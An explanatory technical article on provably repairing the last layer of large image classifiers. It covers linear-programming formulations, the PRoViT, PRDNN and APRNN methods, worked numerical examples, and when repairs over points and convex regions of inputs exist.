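# Provable repair of the last layers of large vision models

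## Image classifiers, their last layer, and what it means to repair them

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "street sign" or "fox squirrel". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of numerical operations (layers) with millions of adjustable numbers (parameters, most of them weights). A training algorithm sets the parameters using labelled examples. A trained classifier still makes mistakes, often in a pattern. For example, it may do well on clear photographs and badly on the same scenes in fog. Provable repair corrects a trained network by changing some of its parameters, and it guarantees by mathematical proof that the changed network gives the right label on every image the user has specified.

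*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) sets out the problem of provable repair for networks in general. Last-layer repair is a narrower version that changes only the last layer of an image classifier. A large feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, and the small last layer turns that list into a score for each label. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) repairs large models this way for thousands of images at once.

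### From image to feature vector

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels with three colour values each, and it has to be prepared before it enters the first layer. For one vision transformer, the PyTorch software library's documentation page *vit_b_16* prescribes a resize, a central crop of 224 by 224 pixels and a rescaling of the colour values, which leaves 150,528 numbers. The preparation differs between models, and PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* warns that using the wrong one can produce incorrect outputs, so the preparation, like the feature extractor, has to stay fixed.

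The extractor reduces those 150,528 numbers to a feature vector of perhaps one or two thousand. Two designs dominate the repair literature.

A convolutional network slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever some local pattern occurs. Later layers run filters over the maps from earlier layers, with a simple nonlinear function in between, and the maps become smaller and more numerous. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet152, a 152-layer network that ends with 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 values. Global average pooling then replaces each map with its mean, and the 2,048 means form the feature vector.

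*Network In Network* (2013) introduced the averaging step. Its design produces one feature map per class and uses each map's average directly as the class score, so there is no separate linear layer for a repair to edit. ResNet keeps a linear layer after the averaging.

A vision transformer does not need convolutions. The one in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches. A 224-by-224 image yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear map turns each patch into a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" model), and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. One extra vector, the class token, joins the sequence. It does not come from any patch and starts out the same for every image.

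The 197 vectors then pass through 12 encoder blocks. In each block, a self-attention step updates every vector with a weighted mixture drawn from the whole sequence, so information from anywhere in the picture can reach the class token. A small two-layer network then processes each vector on its own. After the last block and a final normalisation, the class token's 768 numbers are the feature vector.

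### From feature vector to class scores

From this point on, the two designs work alike. *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020) gives the usual form of the last layer as y = Wx + b. Written out for one class c, with v for the feature vector, it is

score of class c = w_c · v + b_c

where w_c is a list of weights, one per feature, and b_c is a single number, the bias. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The class with the highest score (also known as the logit) is the prediction. Many networks go on to convert scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, but this leaves their order unchanged. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the others, so a positive margin means a correct answer.

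In a toy classifier with two features, two labels and zero biases, a foggy photograph of a street sign has the feature vector (1, 0.5). The weights are (1, 2) for "street sign" and (3, 0) for "mailbox". Street sign scores 1 + 1 = 2 and mailbox scores 3, so the classifier labels the photograph "mailbox", with a margin of −1. Editing the first street-sign weight from 1 to 2.5 raises the street-sign score to 3.5, which corrects the label.

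But the same weight also multiplies the first feature of every other image. Before the edit, a photograph of a real mailbox with features (1, 0.3) scored 3 for "mailbox" and 1.6 for "sign". The edit raises its "sign" score to 3.1, so the classifier now mislabels it. Much of the work in last-layer repair goes into fixing the foggy sign without misclassifying the mailbox.

Real last layers are larger, but still small compared with the whole model. ViT-B/16, the Base transformer with 16-pixel patches, has 768 features and 1,000 classes, so its last layer has 768,000 weights and 1,000 biases. The figures below come from the same calculation for ResNet152 and for ViT-L/32, a "Large" transformer with 32-pixel patches. The whole-model sizes are from PyTorch.

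| Model | Features | Last-layer parameters | Whole model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 769,000 | 86.6 million | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/32 | 1,024 | 1,025,000 | 306.5 million | 0.3% |
| ResNet152 | 2,048 | 2,049,000 | 60.2 million | 3.4% |

The size of the last layer depends as much on the number of classes as on the number of features. With two classes instead of a thousand, ViT-B/16 would have only 1,538 last-layer parameters. *WARP* (2026), a guaranteed repair method for language transformers, edits the second-to-last layer because a two-class last layer has too few parameters to satisfy a growing list of requirements.

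### What counts as a repair

Nawas and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a self-driving vehicle whose classifier handles street signs and traffic lights poorly in bad weather. An engineer who finds the problem collects and labels foggy photographs of street signs. These labeled images are the repair set.

A repair specification states what the repaired network must do. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) defines it as pairing each input with a condition on the network's output. For a classifier, the condition is that the correct class scores higher than every other class, meaning the margin is positive. Pointwise repair meets such a specification on a finite list of images.

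A finite list of images cannot cover every thickness of fog. Sotoudeh and Thakur take a clear image and a foggy copy of it and consider the straight line between them, found by blending their pixel values. Each point on the line is an image with a different amount of fog, and region repair guarantees the right answer on all of these infinitely many images. Tao and colleagues state the general version with polytopes, which are flat-sided regions described by their corners. The condition must hold at every point of the convex hull of the corners, the smallest convex region that contains them. A line segment is a polytope with two corners, and a single image is a polytope with one, so pointwise repair is a special case. Blending two pictures only imitates fog, so a photograph taken on a slightly misty morning may not lie on the line, in which case the guarantee does not cover it.

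A repair method is sound if every repaired network it returns meets the specification, and complete if it finds a repair whenever one exists. The method of Nawas and colleagues is sound but not complete, so it may fail to find a repair that exists. Completeness also depends on which edits are allowed. A procedure could find every possible last-layer repair and still miss one that requires a change deeper in the network.

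Soundness concerns the specified images and nothing else. For the effect on the rest, researchers measure accuracy before and after on two further sets of images:

- Drawdown is the accuracy lost on ordinary test images. If the classifier labelled 81% of them correctly before the repair and 79% after, drawdown is 2 percentage points. A negative value means that the repair happened to help.
- Generalisation is the accuracy gained on images that resemble the repair set but are not in it, such as foggy street signs that the engineer never collected. A rise from 20% to 60% is a generalisation of 40 points.

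Neither number comes with a guarantee, and both depend on the choice of images. This is especially true of generalisation, since "similar" can mean anything from another photograph of the same sign to a different sign in a different country.

Repair is also applied to models that are already accurate. *RepTran* (2026), a search-based repair method for transformers, starts from a vision transformer that correctly labels 91.18% of test images on a 100-class benchmark, on the grounds that well-trained models may still need fixing for specific kinds of misbehaviour.

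### How repair differs from verification and retraining

Verification checks whether a network has some property, without changing the network. *Prophecy* (2025) gives the typical form of such a property as "for all inputs that satisfy A, the output satisfies B." A verifier tries to prove this statement and may return a counterexample if it is false. These proofs take a lot of computation for networks with many layers. Verification can help with repair because, as Nawas and colleagues point out, a verifier's counterexamples can go directly into a repair set.

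To retrain the network, the engineer adds the foggy signs to the original training data and runs training again. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, this takes days or weeks even for SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, and can introduce new errors elsewhere. It also doesn't guarantee that the network will classify the added images correctly. Fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights on the new images alone, takes less computation but has a higher risk of drawdown. When fine-tuning fails, the engineer cannot tell whether no solution exists or whether a different learning rate would have found one.

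Fine-tuning and provable repair overlap when the repair set is finite, because anyone can check the result by running the network on each image. Nawas and colleagues therefore count fine-tuning as a provable repair method if it continues until the network classifies every repair image correctly, though it may never stop. A region contains infinitely many images, which nobody can check one by one, so showing that a repair holds across the region requires a proof.

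### Why freeze the feature extractor

The last layer is mathematically easier to repair because changing it affects the scores linearly, whereas a change to an early layer passes through all the nonlinear steps after it. Finding new weights for the last layer is therefore a linear program, a well-understood kind of optimisation problem.

There are also practical reasons. The original training data may be lost, or it may be private medical records or another company's property. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that privacy rules can oblige companies to delete it. Freezing the extractor also saves computation, because each repair image needs to pass through it only once and all further computation uses the stored feature vectors. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the same shortcut for quick evaluations, fitting a linear map to frozen features where fine-tuning would have taken too much computation.

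One extractor can also serve several tasks, each with its own last layer. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2022) made a similar case in *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers*, where they adapted only the attention layers to new tasks so that the tasks could share most of their weights. Editing only the last layer lets tasks share nearly all of their weights.

Freezing the feature extractor can lower accuracy. PyTorch distributes two versions of ViT-B/16 that start from the same pre-trained weights. The version with a frozen extractor and a newly trained linear classifier reaches 81.9% accuracy on ImageNet, while the version with every layer tuned reaches 85.3%. The fully tuned version also takes larger images as input, so freezing may account for only part of the gap.

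### The datasets

**ImageNet**, the standard dataset for large classifiers, has 1,000 classes. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) lists 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 test images. Repair researchers usually measure drawdown on those 50,000 images, which make up the validation set.

**ImageNet-C** consists of the same validation images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, including fog, snow, frost and blur, each at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) purely as a test and asked that nobody train on it. If a repair set includes some of these images, the repaired model's accuracy on the rest is not comparable with ordinary ImageNet-C scores. *SwordBench* (2026), an evaluation of methods for steering image models, leaves out the harshest level because the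 damage often hides the object. Repairing a model on such images may require a label that no person could determine from the picture.

**Natural Adversarial Examples**, or ImageNet-A, has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. It comes from the 2019 paper of the same name by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, who kept only pictures that ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet152, got wrong, and then selected clear ones by hand. For dragonflies, they went from 81,413 downloaded images to 80. They estimate that people classify about 90% of the photographs correctly.

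**MNIST-C** applies 15 corruptions, including fog, to MNIST, a classic set of small images of handwritten digits. The corruptions were chosen so that a person can still read the digit (*MNIST-C*, 2019).

**ACAS Xu** is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that do not use images. They take a few measurements, such as the position of an approaching aircraft, and output advice on which way to turn. Their safety rules cover ranges of situations (for example, never turn towards an approaching aircraft within a certain distance), so they are a natural test for region repair.

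## Proofs for finite sets of images: last-layer repair as a linear program

Pointwise repair of the last layer means finding new weights and biases that give every image in the repair set a positive margin. With the feature extractor frozen, the problem consists of labelled feature vectors and many unknown weights.

### Why fixed features make the problem linear

When a classifier is in use, the weights are known and the features vary from image to image. In a repair it is the other way round. For an image with feature vector v and correct class l, the requirement that l beats some other class c is

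(w_l · v + b_l) − (w_c · v + b_c) > 0

Here v is a list of known numbers, and the unknowns are the weight vectors and biases. The unknowns are multiplied only by known numbers, so the requirement is a linear inequality. For the foggy street sign with features (1, 0.5), the first "sign" weight plus half the second, plus the bias, must exceed the same sum for "mailbox". A classifier with n classes gives n − 1 such inequalities per image, and a repair must satisfy all of them. Linear programming finds, in polynomial time, the weights closest to the originals that do so.

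The method does not depend on the feature extractor's architecture. Convolutional and attention-based extractors are both highly nonlinear, but the repair uses only their outputs on the chosen images.

The requirement that the correct class score higher than every other class fits into a linear program because it is a list of linear conditions joined by "and". A requirement containing an "or" does not fit directly. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also edits only the final layer, but its fairness requirement contains an "or", so it needs the big-M method, which uses a very large constant, to remove the "or".

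### Why an inner layer is harder

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, work through a toy network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two outputs. If every weight may change, each class score contains an unknown multiplied by a ReLU of other unknowns. Restricting the edit to one layer removes these products, but the unknowns still pass through a ReLU unless that layer is the last one.

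Sotoudeh and Thakur state that repairing a single layer is NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, and Tao and colleagues repeat this for networks that contain only ReLUs. Both cite Goldberger and colleagues, who show how to rewrite single-layer repair as a verification problem, which is NP-complete. This does not quite prove that repair is NP-hard, because an easy problem can also be rewritten as a hard one. A proof would have to rewrite a known NP-hard problem as single-layer repair.

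Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, consider a network that adds up the outputs of two ReLU units. They prove that, given some inputs and the exact output wanted for each, it is NP-hard to decide whether any weights for the two units produce all of those outputs. Their proof encodes 3SAT, a logic problem, as training examples. With only one ReLU unit, the same question can be answered in polynomial time.

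That result concerns exact numerical outputs, whereas a classifier only needs to rank the right class first. Repair is still hard under this weaker requirement when further ReLU layers follow the edited one. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some permitted input makes a network's output satisfy given linear conditions. The problem is already NP-hard with one hidden layer. Any such problem can be turned into a repair problem by putting an editable layer in front of the network and giving that layer one fixed image. Choosing the layer's weights then amounts to choosing the network's input, so a fast method for repairing inner layers would also solve the reachability problem fast.

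The difficulty comes from the on/off state of each ReLU on each image. Once every state is fixed, the remaining problem is linear, but 100 ReLUs and 10 images give 1,000 states to choose. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) writes each choice as an either/or constraint in a mixed-integer quadratic program, a much harder kind of problem than a linear program. Tao and colleagues instead fix the states in advance and solve a linear program for the weights. Their program can fail even when a repair exists with other states. Repairing only the last layer avoids these choices because no ReLUs follow it.

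### The standard program

The standard linear program for last-layer repair is

minimise the size of the change to the weights and biases

subject to (w_l − w_c) · v + b_l − b_c ≥ m, for every repair image (v, l) and every class c other than l

The engineer picks m, a small positive margin. The toy network of Goldberger and colleagues shows why it is needed. For their example input, the last layer receives the features (0, 2) and gives the scores −2 and 2, and the repair should give the first class the higher score. They require only that the first score be at least as large as the second. The smallest edit changes two weights by 1 each and leaves both scores at 0. They define a classifier as breaking ties arbitrarily, so the repaired network may still return the wrong label. With a strict inequality, no smallest edit exists, because a change of exactly 1 fails and any change slightly above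 1 succeeds. Nawas and colleagues write their constraints as strict inequalities and give no value for m, whereas *WARP* has an explicit positive margin.

The choice of m does not affect whether a repair exists. If some weights give every repair image a positive margin, multiplying the whole last layer by a large enough number raises every margin above m. However, a larger m requires a larger edit. In practice, m must also exceed the solver's numerical tolerance, which is checked by running the network on the repair set at the end.

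There are two usual ways to measure the size of the change, and both fit into a linear program.

- The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single parameter. The program gets one extra variable t, requires every change to lie between −t and t, and minimises t.
- The l1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. Each parameter gets its own bound t_j, and the program minimises the sum of the bounds.

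Sotoudeh and Thakur include the l1 norm in a linear program by using auxiliary variables to represent its absolute values. Goldberger and colleagues had thought that these absolute values ruled out a linear program.

The two norms produce very different edits. Goldberger and colleagues changed the output layer of a small digit classifier to give one chosen image a new label. Under l∞, the edit changed almost all of the layer's 1,500 weights, none by more than about 0.32. Under l1, it changed a single weight by about 35. Tao and colleagues combine both norms and also penalise changes to the network's outputs on the repair set. These outputs are linear in the last layer's weights, so the problem remains a linear program.

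The standard program is sound because its constraints are the specification with a margin added. Sotoudeh and Thakur also prove that its solution is the smallest possible edit to the chosen layer. Their theorem covers any layer of a "decoupled" network, which uses one copy of its weights to set the activation states and another to compute the values. If the edited layer is a linear last layer, one copy is enough, so the repaired network keeps its original architecture.

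With n classes, p features and r repair images, the program has n × p + n variables and (n − 1) × r constraints, not counting those that encode the norm. For ViT-B/16 and 700 images, that is 769,000 variables and 699,300 constraints. Each constraint compares two classes and involves up to 1,538 variables, so the full program contains more than a billion coefficients.

### A worked example

Take a last layer with two features and three classes. The weight vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the biases are zero. An image with feature vector (2, 1) belongs to class 2. Its scores are 2, 1 and −3, so the classifier wrongly picks class 1. For class 2 to win by a margin of 0.1, its score must increase by 1.1 relative to the score of class 1.

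Suppose the repair may edit only class 2, which has two weights and a bias. If none of them changes by more than t, class 2's score rises by at most 2t + t + t = 4t. The score must rise by 1.1, so the smallest sufficient t is 1.1 / 4 = 0.275. The new weights are (0.275, 1.275) and the new bias is 0.275, which gives class 2 a score of 2.1 against 2 for class 1.

If the repair may edit classes 1 and 2, it can raise class 2's score by 4t and lower class 1's by 4t. The gap closes by 8t, so t = 0.1375 is enough. Class 2 then scores 1.55 and class 1 scores 1.45. Editing class 3 would not help, because its score is already far below the others. The optimum of the standard program under the l∞ norm is therefore 0.1375.

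Another image, at (1.5, 1), belongs to class 1. Before the repair, it scored 1.5 for class 1 and 1 for class 2, so the classifier got it right. The edit to class 2 alone raises its class-2 score to 1.5 × 0.275 + 1.275 + 0.275 = 1.9625, and the classifier gets it wrong. A class-1 image at (2, 0.5) is still classified correctly, because its class-2 score rises from 0.5 to 1.4625, which is below its class-1 score of 2.

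Spreading the edit over both classes halves the largest change, but the image at (1.5, 1) is still misclassified. Its scores become 1.019 for class 1 and 1.481 for class 2, with the same difference as before, 0.4625. The two edits produce exactly the same boundary between classes 1 and 2 because that boundary depends only on the difference between the two weight vectors. A smaller edit therefore does not always have less effect on other images. Minimizing the l1 norm would give a different repair, such as raising the first class-2 weight by 0.55 and changing nothing else, which also misclassifies the image at (1.5, 1).

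### The reduced program

In the standard program for ViT-B/16, most variables belong to classes that do not appear in the repair set. There is no obvious need, for example, to change the "dragonfly" weights to repair images of street signs and traffic lights. PRoViT, the method of Nawas and colleagues, therefore uses a linear program that edits only the weight vectors and biases of the classes that occur as correct labels in the repair set. K denotes this set of classes, and k is its size.

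The scores of all other classes stay as they were, so they are known numbers. Each repair image with correct class l then needs two kinds of constraint:

1. The new score of l exceeds the new score of every other class in K.
2. The new score of l exceeds the largest score that any class had on this image before the repair.

Constraint 1 ensures that the correct class scores higher than every other class in K. Constraint 2 ensures that it also scores higher than the largest old score, and therefore higher than every class outside K, since those classes keep their old scores. The repair is therefore sound, because the correct class has the highest score on every image in the repair set.

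The program has k × p + k variables and k × r constraints. With 14 classes among the 700 images, the two programs compare as follows.

| ViT-B/16, 700 images | Standard program | Reduced program, 14 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 769,000 | 10,766 |
| Constraints | 699,300 | 9,800 |
| Coefficients, written out in full | about 1.08 billion | about 14.5 million |

Both counts fall by a factor of about 71, which is roughly 1,000 divided by 14. On this repair set, Nawas and colleagues measured a 107-fold speedup, and the standard program ran out of memory beyond 700 images.

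Constraint 2 is stricter than the proof requires. To beat the classes outside K, the correct class only needs a score above their largest old score. The published constraint uses the largest old score among all classes, including scores that the repair replaces, so an image the network already classifies correctly must end up with a higher correct-class score than before. In the main experiments, between 16% and 24% of the repair set was correct from the start. Even if the network classified every image correctly, leaving it unchanged would violate the constraint.

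In the worked example, constraint 2 doubles the largest change needed. Let the repair set contain the misclassified image at (2, 1) and the correctly classified class-1 image at (2, 0.5), so that K consists of classes 1 and 2. The edit with a largest change of 0.1375 handles both images, with margins of 0.1 and 0.5375, but constraint 2 rules it out. The highest old score at (2, 1) was 2, so the class-2 score has to reach 2.1 for the same margin of 0.1, and lowering the class-1 score no longer helps. The largest change goes back up to 0.275.

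So the reduced program can exclude the best repair, but it has a solution exactly when the standard program does. Given a solution to the standard program, we can copy its weights for the classes in K and add the same large constant to all of their biases. Comparisons within K do not change, and a large enough constant lifts every correct score above the scores of all classes outside K. Nawas and colleagues describe PRoViT as incomplete, which is right for repairs of the whole network, but its linear program is complete for last-layer repairs.

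Adding a constant to the biases also raises the scores of the repaired classes on every image, including previously correct images of other classes, so a program that relies on it risks drawdown. A simple remedy would be to take the maximum in constraint 2 over only the classes outside K. The program would stay linear and the same size, and the soundness proof would still hold. Nawas and colleagues also write that the reduced program becomes the standard one when the repair set covers all classes. The two programs then have the same variables, but the reduced one still has constraint 2 as an extra constraint on each image.

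### Fine-tuning before or instead of the linear program

PRoViT has two other variants, and both involve fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning variant, PRoViT-FT, adjusts only the last layer and stops once the network classifies every repair image correctly. The usual training loss for classifiers is a convex function of the last-layer weights, so with suitably small steps the procedure eventually finds a repair if one exists. If none exists, it runs forever. Unlike the linear program, it is not designed to keep the edit small.

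The combined variant, PRoViT-FT+LP, runs one iteration of last-layer fine-tuning and then tests the network on the repair set. It stops if every image is correct; otherwise, it passes the tuned network to the reduced program, which corrects the remaining errors. The soundness proof still applies because it holds for any starting weights. But the program now minimises the distance from the tuned weights, so the total edit to the original network may not be the smallest possible. The old scores in constraint 2 also come from the tuned network.

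Fine-tuning tends to generalise better and the linear program tends to cause less drawdown, which is the reason for combining them. On text transformers, however, *WARP* reports that a solver step after fine-tuning destroys the generalisation gained from it.

### When a repair exists

A last-layer repair nearly always exists for a small repair set. A set of feature vectors is affinely independent if none of them is a weighted combination of the others with weights that add up to 1 (negative weights are allowed). Two different vectors always qualify, and so do three that do not lie on one line. For any choice of scores on the images in such a set, linear algebra gives weights and a bias for each class that produce those scores. Choosing a score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others therefore repairs every image in the set.

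At most p + 1 vectors with p features can be affinely independent, so the limit is 769 images for ViT-B/16, 1,025 for ViT-L/32 and 2,049 for ResNet152. Within this limit, if the images' feature vectors are affinely independent, a repair exists for any labels, including random ones. A successful repair of 700 images on ViT-B/16 may therefore be weak evidence that the features carry the right information.

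This limit does not depend on the number of classes, which weakens *WARP*'s argument against editing a two-class last layer. Such a layer has fewer weights, but each image also imposes only one inequality instead of 999. The layer can still fit p + 1 independent feature vectors with any labels.

Above the limit, a repair exists only if the features separate the labels. With two labels in the repair set, this means that the convex hulls of their feature vectors must not touch. With three or more labels, every pair must be separable in this way, but that is not sufficient, because the comparisons share weight vectors and the same weights must satisfy all of them. Nawas and colleagues repaired 2,000 images on ViT-B/16, far more than 769, so in that case the features separated the labels.

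Repair is clearly impossible when two images have identical feature vectors but different labels, because any last layer gives them the same scores. An extension of the worked example shows a less obvious case. Suppose the image at (2, 1) must be class 2, while the images at (1.5, 1) and (2.5, 1) must be class 1. Let g be the class-2 score minus the class-1 score. The specification requires g to be at least 0.1 at (2, 1) and at most −0.1 at the other two points. But g is a linear function of the features plus a constant, and (2, 1) is halfway between the other two points, so g at (2, 1) is the average of its values there. That average is at most −0.1, so no choice of weights can meet all three requirements.

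Every infeasible linear program has a proof of this kind, in which its inequalities, each multiplied by a non-negative number, add up to an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 0.4. Here the multipliers are 2 for the middle image and 1 for each of its neighbours. A solver can return the multipliers, and anyone can check the sum without trusting the solver. The images with non-zero multipliers are a good place to look for a wrong label.

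Sotoudeh and Thakur prove the corresponding general result that if their program has no solution, no edit to the chosen layer of the decoupled network meets the specification. For the last layer, this means that no choice of weights and biases works, though changing an earlier layer could still separate the conflicting images.

An engineer who still wants a partial repair can add slack variables, which let some images miss the margin, and penalize the shortfall. *WARP* uses slack variables for its repair images during its search, but stops only when every margin holds. If a last-layer program keeps the slack, the guarantee covers only the images that reach a positive margin.

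### Protecting images that are already correct

The standard program did not protect the image at (1.5, 1) because it was not in the repair set. Adding constraints for correctly classified images fixes this. *WARP* calls these images the remain set and requires each to keep its current label with a positive margin. In the last-layer program, these constraints have the same form as those for the repair set.

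In the worked example, protecting (1.5, 1) is possible but raises the largest change from 0.1375 to 0.7. The images (1.5, 1) and (2, 1) differ only by 0.5 in the first feature, and the classifier must now assign the first to class 1 and the second to class 2, each with a margin of 0.1. Several edits of this size are optimal, and some of them misclassify the image at (2, 0.5), which had been safe until then. Adding that image as a constraint excludes those edits and leaves the largest change at 0.7. One solution has weights (0.3, 0.2) and bias 0.65 for class 1, and weights (0.7, 0.8) and bias −0.65 for class 2. Because the three images are affinely independent, a repair that satisfies all of them was guaranteed to exist.

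Protected images count towards the limit of p + 1, like repair images, and make the program larger. Protecting all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would add about 50 million constraints to the standard program. It could only protect images that the network classifies correctly and that can be separated from the repair set by their features.

The reduced program needs only k constraints and no new variables to protect an image whose class is outside K. The image's correct score is fixed, so the program only has to keep the new scores of the k edited classes below it. Constraint 2 has to be left out for such an image because it would require the fixed score to exceed itself. The k constraints also limit how far the biases of the edited classes can rise, so the reduced program may fail where the standard program, which can edit every class, would find a repair.

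## Proofs for whole regions of images: from input region to feature polytope

A region contains infinitely many images, but a linear program can have only finitely many constraints, so region repair needs a finite list of constraints that covers every image. The last layer receives only feature vectors, so with a frozen extractor this list depends only on the set of feature vectors that the region's images produce, called the region's feature set.

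### How a ReLU extractor reshapes a region

Take a toy camera with two pixels, x and y, and an extractor with two ReLU units:

features = (max(x + y, 0), max(y − x, 0))

The region is the line segment where y is 0 and x runs from −1 to 1, and every image in it should get the label "sign". The features on this segment are (max(x, 0), max(−x, 0)). When x is positive, only the first ReLU is on and the features are (x, 0). When x is negative, only the second is on and the features are (0, −x). The segment therefore splits at x = 0 into two pieces, each of which maps to a straight segment of features. Together, these feature segments form an L with its corner at the origin. The L is not convex. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), because no image in the region has two non-zero features.

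Larger ReLU networks behave the same way. A linear region is a set of inputs on which every ReLU keeps the same on/off state. Within each region, the extractor is a linear map plus a constant, so it maps polytopes to polytopes. The feature set of an input polytope is therefore a union of polytopes, one for each linear region the input polytope crosses, and this union is usually not convex.

The number of pieces depends heavily on the dimension of the input polytope. In the worst case, it grows exponentially with the size of the network. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results in which the expected number grows more slowly, in proportion to the number of ReLUs raised to the power of the polytope's dimension. For 1,000 ReLUs, that is on the order of a thousand pieces along a line, a million across a plane and 10^15 in five dimensions.

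### Why the convex hull is enough

The last layer cannot exploit the gaps in a non-convex feature set. For the correct class l and another class j, let c be the difference of their weight vectors, w_l − w_j, and let d be the difference of their biases, b_l − b_j. The repair must satisfy

c · v + d ≥ margin

for every feature vector v in the set and every other class j. For fixed weights, each of these inequalities holds on one side of a flat boundary, which is a convex set. The feature vectors that satisfy all of them form an intersection of convex sets, which is again convex.

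A last layer is correct on the whole feature set exactly when it is correct on the set's convex hull. The vectors it classifies correctly form a convex set. If this set contains the feature set, it also contains the hull, because the hull is the smallest convex set containing the feature set. The converse holds because the hull contains the feature set.

The hull of finitely many polytopes is a polytope, and every point in it is a weighted average of its vertices. If the inequality holds at the vertices, it therefore holds throughout the hull. This reduces region repair to pointwise repair, with the vertices in place of images. In the toy example, the hull is the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so enforcing the inequality at three feature vectors covers infinitely many images. The guarantee also covers feature vectors inside the triangle that no image in the region produces,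 but this doesn't make the repair harder to find.

A last layer can be correct at the corners of the input region and still be wrong inside it. In the toy region, the corners x = −1 and x = 1 have features (0, 1) and (1, 0). A last layer whose score difference is v1 + v2 − 0.5 gives both corners 0.5, which is correct, but gives the image at x = 0 a difference of −0.5. That image has features (0, 0), a vertex missing from the corners because it comes from the middle of the region, where the ReLUs switch. Tao and colleagues give a similar example with a network whose output should stay between 0 and 0.4 for all inputs from 1.5 to 3. After they repair the two endpoints, the outputs there are 0.35 and 0.4, but the output at 2 is 0.532.

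The convex-hull argument holds for any extractor, not only those with ReLUs. But if the extractor is not piecewise linear, the hull may have infinitely many extreme points, which cannot all be listed.

If the whole specification has only one label, a repair always exists, because raising that label's bias far enough gives it the highest score on any bounded set of features. A repair can fail to exist only when the specification contains a second label or protects other images.

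### When the argument fails

The argument works only if the acceptable feature vectors form a convex set. A specification that accepts either of two classes breaks this condition. Suppose a feature vector (v1, v2) gives class 1 a score of v1 and class 2 a score of v2, while class 3 always scores 0.6, and that classes 1 and 2 are both acceptable. Class 1 wins at (1, 0) and class 2 wins at (0, 1). Halfway between them, classes 1 and 2 both score 0.5, so class 3 wins and the midpoint is not acceptable.

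One of the ACAS Xu safety rules has this form, since it permits two different advisories. Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced it with a stricter rule that requires, at each vertex of each linear region, whichever of the two advisories the original network ranked higher there. They state that any network that satisfies the stricter rule also satisfies the original one. This follows within a linear region if all its vertices are assigned the same advisory. If they are assigned different ones, a third advisory could still rank highest somewhere between them, as class 3 does above. Choosing one advisory for each linear region would prevent this, but the linear program might then miss a repair that a different choice would allow.

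An "or" is less of a problem when it applies to the region as a whole. The fairness rule in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* requires that everyone in a group of similar people get a positive decision, or that everyone get a negative one. For each option, the acceptable features form a convex set. A single yes/no variable per group can therefore encode the choice, but this turns the linear program into a mixed-integer one.

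The argument also fails when a nonlinearity lies among the edited layers, because the scores are no longer linear in the frozen features and the linear regions move as the weights change. In a small example by Sotoudeh and Thakur, changing one first-layer weight from 1 to 2 moves the boundary between two linear regions from x = 1 to x = 0.5, so a list of vertices from the original network would be out of date. Their decoupled network avoids this problem, as does a last-layer repair, because the edit leaves every ReLU's on/off state unchanged.

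### Listing the linear regions

PRDNN, the method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, exactly computes the network's linear regions inside each polytope in the specification. It lists the vertices of each region and gives every vertex the constraints of the polytope it came from. It then runs pointwise repair on these vertices, called key points.

On a line, the regions are simple to find. The input to each first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate along the line, so it crosses zero at most once, and each crossing cuts the line. Within each piece, the inputs to the next layer's ReLUs also change at a constant rate, so the same step can be repeated layer by layer. The toy region has one cut, at x = 0, and its key points are −1, 0 and 1.

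A key point on the boundary between two linear regions normally needs two sets of constraints, one for each side, because a decoupled network's output may be discontinuous there after the edit. In a last-layer repair one set is enough, since the frozen features have the same value at that point from either side. Some key points may also fall inside the convex hull of the others, in which case their constraints are redundant and only make the program larger.

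This method is sound and complete for last-layer repair, but the number of key points restricts PRDNN to lines and planes in practice. The method requires an extractor made of finitely many linear pieces.

### Forcing a region into one linear piece

APRNN, the method of Tao and colleagues, avoids the enumeration by changing the network so that each polytope lies within a single linear region. It takes each ReLU's on/off state from a reference point, such as one of the polytope's corners, and uses the linear program to constrain the ReLU's input to the matching sign at every corner.

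If these sign constraints hold at the corners, they also hold in the interior. When the network before the edited layer is linear on the polytope, the input to each ReLU in that layer at any interior point is a weighted average of its values at the corners. If those values have the same sign, so does their average, and the ReLU stays in the same state throughout the polytope. The same reasoning then applies to the next layer. Once the whole network is linear on the polytope, correct outputs at the corners guarantee correct outputs everywhere inside.

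Each linear program may change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. APRNN usually needs several of these programs. The earlier ones adjust the parameters so that no ReLU switches between active and inactive within a polytope, and the last one imposes the specification. The total time is polynomial in the number of corners and the size of the network.

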